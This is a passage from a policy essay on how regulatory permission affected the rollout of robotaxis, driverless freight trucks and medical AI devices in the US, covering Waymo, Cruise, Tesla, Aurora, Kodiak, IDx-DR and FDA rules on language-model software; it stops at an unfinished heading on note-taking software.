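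Free rides still give a company experience, but they discourage it from running many vehicles. A hypothetical van making 20 trips a day at $15 each would bring in $300 a day. Offering those rides for free for 198 days would mean giving up about $59,000, more than many new minivans cost. The company therefore has good reason to keep most of its vans in the depot until it can charge. Phoenix complicates this account because Waymo did not need the CPUC's approval there, yet fully opened it at the same time as the other cities. Waymo may have wanted one launch for all three cities, or it may have had too few vans to open Phoenix on its own.

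### Cruise and the case for permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, judging that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what they had done. Officials said the company had shown them video of the first stop but not of the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted sending a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Two days after the suspension, Cruise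 stopped driverless service in every state, including Arizona and Texas. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

The episode is the best argument for California's system. The DMV took an entire fleet off the road within about three weeks, without having to prove a crime or wait for a lawsuit. Texas had no comparable permit to withdraw at the time, and its cities could not make rules either. Even under its new law, the state first gives a company time to correct the problem. If the company then requests a hearing and it does not take place within 60 days, the authorisation automatically takes effect again.

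But the permits did not prevent the accident. On 10 August, less than two months earlier, the CPUC had let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city had objected, and its fire department had complained that robotaxis obstructed its crews. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Neither agency had discovered how the car would behave with a person trapped underneath, and a review before deployment could hardly have anticipated that situation.

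The key power was the power to suspend, which a state can have without requiring approval in advance. Arizona used it to stop Uber's tests in 2018. A prior permit adds most when the company already has to supply information that the regulator can check, because a regulator that knows little about a fleet will be slow to notice problems.

Another benefit of the permits is public data. California publishes figures on Waymo's rides, miles and collisions every quarter because the CPUC requires the company to report them. In Texas, nobody outside Tesla had an official count of its robotaxis until a new state law required the company to register them.

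### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Texas law allowed it to run every car without an employee aboard, but Tesla put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced the first public rides without monitors in January 2026. On 28 May the state's register listed 42 Tesla vehicles and 577 Waymo vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without monitors until August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

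For more than a year, Tesla mostly chose not to use the freedom the law gave it, even though its chief executive was impatient. The most likely reason is that the system was not reliable enough. Tesla may also have feared the lawsuits and publicity that would follow a serious crash with no monitor aboard, but that fear would depend on how often it expected its cars to crash.

Mileage grew quickly afterwards. Tesla's driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles in total by late July and over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In the week ending 18 October they covered 438,000 miles in Austin alone. Texas had tightened its law shortly before this, so looser rules cannot explain the growth.

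Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week from April to June, while Tesla's best week was 558,000. Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that he was responding to a chart that compared Tesla's best week in Austin with Waymo's average there in the same quarter, which was 406,000 miles a week.

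In California, Tesla's service has an employee in the driver's seat and runs under the kind of permit that a limousine company holds. Until August 2026, the technical limit that kept monitors in the Austin cars explained this supervision as well as the law did. Since then the law has become a better explanation, because Tesla now runs cars without monitors in Texas, which it may not do in California. But Road to Autonomy reported in August that Tesla did not hold a DMV testing permit for autonomous vehicles, so it was still near the start of the permit process.

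### Cars without steering wheels

Federal law adds a limit that applies in every state. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, without needing government approval before sale, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a vehicle does not comply. Some of these standards assume that a car has controls for a human driver. Waymo avoided most of this difficulty by fitting its system to cars with a steering wheel and pedals.

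Zoox designed a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, so it asked NHTSA for an exemption. It began giving free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 but could not charge for them. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August. As with the Ojai, the company was already carrying passengers free and began charging soon after it got permission. Waiting for permission delayed fares by at most 11 months. General Motors asked for a similar exemption for Cruise's Origin in 2022 and gave up on the vehicle two years later, still without a decision.

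Tesla took the opposite approach with the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. It certified the car itself and began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Tesla maintains that the federal rules on manual controls do not apply to the car, but the agency is less sure (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*). Tesla's authorisation in Texas depends on its statement that its system complies with federal law, so a finding against the Cybercab could affect that authorisation too.

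Tesla kept adding cars despite the uncertainty. By 26 November it had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, 285 of them on that day (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders had logged only 518, so many of the others may not have entered service. A legal doubt similar to the one Smith described in 2013 had little effect on Tesla, perhaps because the company was willing to risk a recall.

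New federal rules could also make it easier to deploy cars without manual controls, Curry (2026) reported in July in *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*. If the government rewrites the standards, companies will no longer need a temporary exemption that caps the number of cars, and this change would help Zoox more than Waymo.

### Where the cars are

Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates for September 2026: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin. Atlanta and Miami had about 200 each, and most newer cities had 100 or fewer. The minimum figures add up to about 3,600 cars, 58% of them in California.

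California's share of Waymo's mileage is almost the same. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, up 18% from the second. That implies about 28 million in the second quarter, or 56% of the 50.7 million miles Waymo drove nationally. If its cars carried passengers as often elsewhere as they did in California, Waymo gave about 580,000 rides a week that quarter, compared with its target of a million a week by the end of the year.

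California has the most demanding permits and the most driverless taxis. The permits may still have held that number down, and they have probably kept out some of Waymo's competitors. But once Waymo had its approvals, it could add cars in the approved areas without applying for each one. Drone companies under the waiver system had no comparable way to expand.

Waymo also has more permission than it uses. The August approval extended the area in its state filings from 5 counties to 18, and the company said it would expand gradually. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in the spring and summer of 2026, even where the law allowed it to use them. Its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record of about 357,000 in September as freeway service returned.

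By then the fleet was growing faster than the number of rides. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the company had added cars ahead of demand, was moving cars to prepare for new areas, or was spreading them less efficiently while the freeways were partly closed to them. If most of the empty miles came from cars waiting for customers, another permit would have helped Waymo less than more riders in the places it already served.

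## Driverless freight trucks: Texas, California and private oilfield roads

Driverless freight trucks have spread in places that require little or no permission, whereas Waymo keeps most of its cars in the state with the most demanding permits. Pittsburgh-based Aurora Innovation began hauling freight without a driver in Texas in 2025. Its rival Kodiak AI, from Mountain View, California, started earlier on private roads in the Permian Basin, the oil region of west Texas and New Mexico. Both sell a driving system that goes into another company's truck, so the three settings below involve much the same product.

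| Roads | Legal position of driverless trucks | First driverless freight | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California highways | Prohibited until April 2026, then permits in stages | None yet | Tests with safety drivers |
| Texas highways | No permit needed until May 2026, then a simple state authorisation | Aurora, April 2025 | 25 Aurora trucks across the southern states, July 2026 |
| Private roads in the Permian Basin | No permit from a road authority | Kodiak, December 2024 | 37 trucks, September 2026 |

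### California's weight limit

California's DMV used to exclude vehicles rated for a maximum loaded weight of 10,001 pounds or more from its self-driving permits. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, so the limit excluded every big truck and many delivery vans. Trucking companies could not get a permit for these vehicles even with a safety driver at the wheel. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the absence of driverless trucks partly to organised labour, which also supported bills to restrict or ban them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human operator in heavy trucks.

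California's DMV took 20 months to change the rule, from August 2024 to final approval on 28 April 2026, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. The process included a public hearing followed by two further revisions. A trucking company must now obtain the same three DMV permits as a robotaxi company, progressing from tests with a safety driver to deployment. It also needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

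California requires heavy trucks to cover 500,000 miles in each phase of testing, ten times the distance for cars, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Few companies have logged that many driverless miles anywhere. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June 2026, after 14 months of service.

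Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). In September, Kodiak began hauling produce from Fresno to Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026).

California's ban probably pushed some of this work to Texas. Kodiak is based in California but built its freight business in Texas, and it got a California permit within four months of the new rules. But Texas also has long, dry highways and heavy freight traffic between its large cities, so companies might have started there even if the two states' laws had been identical. The ban also limited routes that began elsewhere. In late 2025 Aurora was preparing to extend a Texas route to Phoenix, but a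 driverless truck could not legally have continued from there to Los Angeles.

The length of California's permission gap depends on when the trucks became reliable. By December 2026, the gap was 19 months if measured from Aurora's launch in April 2025, or about five months if measured from July 2026, when Aurora launched trucks designed to run without an observer in the cab. It will keep growing while the companies work through the testing phases.

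### Aurora's first fifteen months

Aurora started driverless runs between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025, with one truck that drove only by day and in clear weather. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports more than 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June and the first night runs in July. By late October the company had five trucks, had driven more than 100,000 miles and had added a second route, 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso.

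The trade site Trucking Dive reported that human drivers struggle to finish the El Paso trip in a day. Federal law lets a truck driver drive at most 11 hours before a long rest, and the 600-mile trip takes about that long. A driverless truck can keep going, so here the law gives it an advantage over the driver it replaces.

The total passed 250,000 miles in January 2026, according to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). In July, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told investors that 25 trucks were operating and that he expected a couple of hundred by year-end, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

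Texas did not cap the number of trucks, so the law does not explain why Aurora had only 25 after 15 months. Aurora chose to start in daylight and good weather, and it finished its own validation before opening each new route. It also lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $2 million.

### The truck maker's request

Aurora ran with an empty cab for only a couple of weeks before Paccar, the maker of Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked it to put an observer back. Aurora explained in its *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that Paccar's base vehicle contained certain prototype parts, and said that Aurora's system still did all the driving. Urmson said the observer was not required but that Aurora respected Paccar's prerogative, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

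This is a clear example of private permission. Texas law allowed trucks to run with no one in the cab, and Paccar had no public authority over the road. But Aurora was using Paccar's trucks and wanted Paccar to install Aurora's system on the assembly line, so Aurora could hardly ignore Paccar's request.

Having an observer in the cab, like having a safety driver in a robotaxi, offset much of the labour saving. Aurora still counted the miles as driverless because the observer did not drive. Most of its first 440,000 driverless miles therefore probably had someone in the cab.

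Aurora got around Paccar's request for observers by changing trucks. It bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and hired the engineering company Roush to fit them with its system. In its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised that the new fleet would run "without a partner-requested observer". By the time the fleet launched in July 2026, Paccar's request had kept observers in Aurora's cabs for about 14 months. Aurora could replace a reluctant supplier, which it could not have done with a reluctant state, but it first had to make its system work on a different truck.

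Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the same month that he did not yet plan to remove drivers from the trucks. Volvo, Aurora's other manufacturing partner, plans to start driverless operations in early 2027.

The limit may still have been technical. If the prototype parts were not good enough for a truck with nobody aboard, Paccar made the same judgement a cautious regulator would have made. But if Urmson was right that nobody needed to be in the cab, only Paccar's consent was missing. Paccar also had less to gain than Aurora from taking the risk, because Aurora would earn the driving fees, while an injured motorist might sue both companies.

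### Warning triangles

Aurora faced another obstacle in federal law, which Texas could not change. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than traffic, the driver must put out warning devices within ten minutes, and a driverless truck has nobody on board to do this. The devices are usually three reflective triangles, placed about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck on a divided highway.

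In early 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which then had a truck programme, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the regulator of interstate trucking, for a five-year exemption so they could use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles on the road. *Aurora expands self-driving trucks route to El Paso* pictures beacons of this kind. A beacon comes on at once and spares a person from walking beside fast traffic, but a triangle 200 feet back can warn drivers before they come round a bend and see the truck. FMCSA refused in December 2024 because the companies had not shown that the beacons would be as safe, and Aurora challenged the decision in court.

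Aurora launched four months later anyway. A company with a single truck can keep staff within ten minutes of it, and once Paccar's observer was aboard, that person could put out the warning triangles. Doing the same for hundreds of trucks would cost far more.

In October 2025 FMCSA gave Aurora a waiver from the warning-device rule so it could use the beacons. By statute such a waiver lasts no more than three months, which is a poor basis for buying a fleet. Aurora still kept adding routes and began running trucks without observers in 2026. So the rule could have become the binding limit on a large fleet, but it does not explain why Aurora's was small.

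### Why Kodiak began on private roads

Trucks fitted with Kodiak's driving system carry sand to oil wells for Atlas Energy Solutions, which owns and operates them and pays Kodiak a recurring fee for the system. Atlas had received its first two trucks by the start of 2025 and had 10 by the end of September, according to Kodiak AI's *Best of 2025*. It had 37 a year later. Kodiak expects to complete Atlas's initial order of 100 by mid-2027, according to Wallace (2026), *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*.

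The trucks can legally work around the clock, but they work fewer hours than that. Kodiak AI (2026) reports more than 10,700 hours of paid driverless work by the end of 2025, and CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026) reports about 58,000 by the end of September 2026. If about 28 trucks were in service on average during those nine months, each worked roughly six paid hours a day. They may have spent the rest of the time waiting for loads or repairs, or Atlas may have needed time to put new trucks to work.

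The law poorly explains why Kodiak chose private roads within Texas, because the state had allowed driverless trucks on its highways since 2017. The company's own statements support two other reasons much more strongly: the customer and the easier driving. In February 2026 its chief executive, Don Burnette, said that private roads in the Permian allow heavier loads, according to MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO*. Atlas can therefore move more sand on each trip than on a public highway. This legal advantage of private land also applies to trucks with human drivers.

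Kodiak also says its Permian work gave it nearly two years of low-speed driverless experience before its highway launch. A slow truck on a road closed to the public has more time to stop and fewer other road users to avoid. Kodiak had a customer there for a job its system could already do.

Kodiak has been waiting to complete its own safety case before starting driverless highway service. It plans to begin with five trucks for IKEA on 219 miles of Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Its readiness measure rose from 84% in February 2026 to 93% in early September and 99% by the end of October. This measure tracks progress on the company's safety work, not how safe the truck is. Kodiak had still not started the highway service on 1 December, according to *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026).

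Kodiak had $114 million at the end of September and expected to use about $43 million in the next quarter. At that rate, the money would last about eight months, so the company has good reason to hurry. If a company under that pressure still uses an observer on highway trips where the law does not require one, its system is probably not ready, or at least the company cannot yet show that it is.

### The Teamsters' case for a human operator

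The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, want a trained person in the cab who can take over if the system fails. Critics' fears include faulty technology, cyberattacks and sudden severe weather, according to TribLive. The union is also concerned about jobs, and estimates that California's new rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*).

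In CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an industry policy officer replies that driverless trucks will make freight more efficient, resilient and safe. Supporters add that long-haul driving jobs are hard and companies struggle to fill them, and Aurora cites a perfect safety record over its first 100,000 driverless miles.

That record is too short to prove the union wrong. By the calculation used for Monarch's tractors, 100,000 miles without a crash are consistent with a true rate as high as one crash every 33,000 miles. Large trucks in the United States have roughly one police-reported crash per 600,000 miles. Even California's 500,000 miles, if crash-free, would only rule out rates above about one per 167,000 miles, so the DMV will have to rely heavily on the rest of the safety case. The Teamsters' remedy also has a weakness, because a person who watches a motorway for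 hours with nothing to do may not react in time.

Losing all 400,000 jobs is a distant prospect. The consultancy McKinsey projects that 13% of heavy trucks on American roads will be self-driving by 2035, TribLive reports. If California matched that share and lost jobs in proportion, about 52,000 would be gone by then. The number could be higher, since one truck running day and night can do the work of several drivers, or lower if companies mainly automate routes they cannot staff.

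Paccar made Aurora keep a human in the cab for 14 months, and a legal requirement for an operator would make that arrangement permanent. Aurora kept improving its system and adding routes during those months, so the requirement need not stop development. But a trucking company would pay for both the driving system and the person, and would have little reason to buy the system unless it prevented enough crashes or saved enough fuel to cover its price.

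## Medical AI: devices that need clearance and software that does not

An American hospital can use AI to write up a doctor's notes without approval from any device regulator, but a company that sells AI to find tumours on X-rays has to satisfy the FDA first. Whether software needs review depends on the purpose it is sold for, so a company can avoid review by choosing a different task.

### Three routes to market

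The FDA has authority over software only if it is a medical device, which broadly means that its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The risk to patients largely determines how much review a device gets. The agency has put most AI devices in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

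| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker must show | AI entries to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device, known as the predicate | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | That the device is safe and effective under controls the FDA sets for its type | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, usually through clinical trials | 21 |

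A company using the 510(k) route, officially called "premarket notification", may not sell its device until the FDA clears it. Despite its name, the route therefore requires prior permission, unlike the notice that a mine in Western Australia sends its regulator.

A De Novo decision creates a new category of device, which later companies can use as a predicate. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams when a brain scan appears to show a blocked artery. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 85 more products, from 27 groups of manufacturers, that the FDA had cleared in that category through 510(k) by June 2026.

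A significant change to a device after sale can require another submission, much as Amazon needed new FAA approval for each new drone design. A 2022 statute lets device makers describe planned changes in their original application and make them later without applying again.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Fewer than half of American patients have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a family doctor's clinic do the screening. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. No clinician reads the photographs, so this step is autonomous, but a specialist still decides on treatment.

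*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with diabetic eye disease. Existing clinic staff took the pictures after about four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures and cross-sectional scans, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded. The researchers finalised the software before the trial began and could fully analyse data from 819 participants.

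The system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. Its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2% after statistical adjustment, against a target of 85%. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease who correctly tested negative) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. It detected all 16 people with the most advanced form.

To get enough cases, the researchers recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes. About 19% of the other participants had more than mild disease. In 1,000 patients like those other participants, the system would find about 169 cases, miss 25, and refer about 75 people who did not need a specialist.

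In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough, but the software was probably at least as good at this task. However, it did only this task. It flagged five of 11 people with a possible sign of glaucoma, another cause of blindness, and a specialist might have noticed the other six.

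Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the trial had demanding features that a company free to choose might have skipped. In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97%. Sensitivity was ten points lower in the trial, partly because ordinary staff took the pictures and partly because the reference standard was better. A clinic that relied on the laboratory result would have expected far fewer missed cases.

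The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, about three months after the company filed its De Novo request. The permission gap was short if the trial counts as part of developing the device. It was longer if the company would have sold the device on the laboratory result alone, though many doctors would have wanted a trial even if the FDA had not required one.

### Payment and uptake

After April 2018 clinics could lawfully use IDx-DR, but they could not easily get paid for using it. A billing code for automated analysis of retinal images took effect in January 2021. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, first set a national rate for 2022, at about $45. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, says the system was also included in the American Diabetes Association's standards of care.

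Use remained low even after the code arrived. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims under the code by June 2023. More than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, and each should have regular eye examinations. The claims database did not cover every patient, but even if it missed nine claims in ten, these systems would have done only about 0.2% of the annual examinations due in that period.

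The maker has reported a more impressive figure, deployment in over 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. That count doesn't show how many patients each clinic screens, and it would include clinics that bought the system but rarely use it. The maker accepts liability for the diagnosis by contract, which removes one reason for doctors to refuse the system.

Screening in the clinic can help patients, despite its slow uptake. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial, ACCESS, with 164 young people who had diabetes. All those offered an autonomous examination during a clinic visit had their eyes examined, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

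Making money from the examinations is harder, especially for a small clinic. Suppose a camera costs $12,000 and lasts five years, which works out to $200 a month, and the clinic keeps $15 from each examination after paying for staff time and the software. The clinic must then screen 14 patients a month to pay for the camera. A large diabetes clinic could do that in a morning, but a country doctor might not have 14 suitable patients a month.

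Later systems have made the examination easier. Healio (2024) reported that AEYE-DS, cleared in 2024 for use with a handheld camera, needs only one image of each eye and usually no drops to widen the pupil. If that lowers costs enough for small clinics to offer the examination, the barrier to wider use after 2018 was mostly commercial, because the law had allowed the autonomous examination since that year.

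### Sedasys

Sedasys, a sedation machine from Johnson & Johnson, shows more clearly that permission to use a device does not mean it will be used. It gave patients the drug propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. The machine monitored breathing, oxygen and heart rate, and prompted patients to squeeze a handset to check that they were responsive. If it detected trouble, it reduced or stopped the drug. A doctor and nurse stayed in the room to supervise, but no anaesthetist was needed at the bedside.

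The FDA rejected Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's automated sedation machine, in 2010, although the agency's advisory panel had voted eight to two in favour. It approved the machine in May 2013 after an appeal. Johnson & Johnson announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling Sedasys, which only a few hospitals had used.

The approval came with conditions that made the machine less attractive. Hospitals could use it only for light sedation of fairly healthy adults, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. That requirement weakened the case for the machine, just as requiring visual observers weakened the case for drones. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had fought the approval but softened its position after the FDA set these limits.

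Medicare's payment rules also worked against Sedasys. Medicare paid separately for an anaesthetist during a colonoscopy, but the doctor's own fee already covered light sedation by the doctor's team. A hospital that switched to Sedasys would therefore have to pay for the machine, while the insurer saved money. Many doctors also preferred deeper sedation than Sedasys could provide. It might have sold better without the conditions on its approval, but hospitals still would not have benefited from buying it.

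### What is on the FDA's list

The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, which it updated on 4 September 2026, according to its log, *CDRH New*. Alshahrani copied the whole table in October and counted 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through the 510(k) route. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko) gives the same total and the same number for each route. The list had 1,247 entries in July 2025, according to *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025).

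The total overstates the number of separate products, because a new version of a device can appear as a new entry. Alshahrani reduced the list to about 1,195 distinct devices. The list may also omit some devices, because the FDA finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related words. The agency says in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive.

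Requiring prior permission has not stopped companies from bringing AI devices to market. The FDA authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries on the FDA's list, partly because hospitals hold many digital images to train on and partly because new products have many predicates to choose from. About a quarter of all entries are scanners and other imaging systems, in which AI may only sharpen the image.

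Very few of the devices act without a clinician, but the list does not record autonomy, so it cannot provide an exact count. The first authorisations of autonomous AI were in eye care, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, and the FDA's ophthalmic panel has only ten entries on the list. A newer example is DreaMed's MODI, an app that directly adjusts doses for people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. The FDA cleared it in September 2026, too late for that month's list (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*).

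Autonomy is less advanced in surgery. The surgeon controls every movement in 86% of the surgical robots the FDA has cleared, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*. About 6% can carry out a task such as suturing by themselves while a surgeon supervises.

### Language models and the FDA

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images and includes the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A government spokesperson confirmed this to MedTech Dive. Readers cannot verify this from the FDA's table alone because it has no column for language models.

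The boundary has become less clear. Also in September, DeepHealth announced clearance for a chest X-ray product built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The product marks suspected abnormalities on the image but does not write a report. In November, Harrison.ai said its software for drafting radiology reports had received a breakthrough designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This gives the company closer contact with the FDA during review but does not allow it to sell the product.

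It is hard to tell whether law or engineering explains the absence of language models. A pending application would be good evidence of a legal limit, but the FDA keeps such applications confidential. Engineering could also explain the absence, because the models can give different answers to the same question and state false ones confidently, and a reviewer cannot test every possible conversation.

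In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review medical devices that use generative AI. In it, the agency considers rating devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also suggests assessing the devices' competence roughly as medical schools assess students, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The paper is not even draft guidance and changes no policy. The agency had received hundreds of comments by November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

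Some companies can start sooner through a regulatory sandbox called TEMPO. The FDA may let a maker offer an unauthorised digital device to patients in a particular Medicare payment programme while the maker collects data. The device must not pose a potentially serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the patient's treatment. The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers for each of four groups of conditions (*TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*), and expects them to apply for ordinary authorisation later. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

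### The exclusion for decision software

Most medical uses of language models do not need clearance because the law does not treat them as devices. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for hospital administration, for healthy living unrelated to disease, and for keeping electronic patient records.

The act also excludes some clinical decision software, which gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must work from medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely mainly on the software.

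Suppose a program reads a doctor's typed notes, suggests two antibiotics for a patient's infection and cites the guideline behind each. It probably falls outside device review. If it also analysed the patient's chest X-ray, it would be a device. It would also lose the exclusion if the company sold it to patients, even if its advice were identical, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

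In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on this exclusion. Under the 2022 version, software that offered one specific recommendation, rather than a set of options, did not qualify. Now the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This is enforcement discretion, which the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) describes as the FDA's approach to some low-risk tools that technically are devices. The FDA can reverse this policy more easily than Congress can change a statute, so a company that relies on it has less security than one that relies on the exclusion.

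The FDA also widened its policy on wellness products that month. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, had already used the wellness category in 2024 for a generative AI feature that gives users personalised lifestyle advice, and said the feature needed no submission. In July 2026 Dexcom became the first participant in TEMPO (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). Starting with wellness advice and joining a medical programme when one opened fits the pattern of displacement, though Dexcom may simply have wanted to start with the easier product.

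General chatbots mostly escape review because the FDA judges a product by its intended use, and their makers sell them as general assistants. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Many of those questions are ones a patient might ask a doctor. The law has therefore done little to stop people using language models for medical advice, but it discourages companies from selling them as diagnostic products and from collecting the evidence needed to do so. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

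### Note-taking software

The most popular medical product built on language models records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the medical record. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. This usually counts as administrative work or record-keeping under the Cures Act, but a product that also proposed diagnoses could require review as a device.

American hospitals took up AI note-taking software quickly. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Poon et al., 2025) surveyed 43 American health systems in autumn 2024. All were at least working towards adopting the software, and 53% reported a high degree of success with AI for clinical documentation. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, about 7,260 doctors used note-taking software for more than 2.5 million visits in a little over a year.

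The measured savings are smaller than that enthusiasm suggests. Permanente estimated that its doctors saved nearly 16,000 hours, or about 22 seconds a visit. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or their usual methods for two months. Doctors assigned to Nabla spent about 10% less time on each note than those assigned to their usual methods. The effect of DAX could not be distinguished from zero. Doctors used the software in only about a third of their visits.

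A trial at the University of Wisconsin had more favourable results. Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave a third product, Abridge, to 66 clinicians in randomly ordered groups over 24 weeks. With the software, clinicians spent about half an hour less a day on documentation and had lower burnout scores. They knew when they had the software, which may have affected their answers about burnout. But not having to type during a conversation could matter to doctors even if their total documentation time hardly changes.

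### Did note-taking spread because it needed no clearance?

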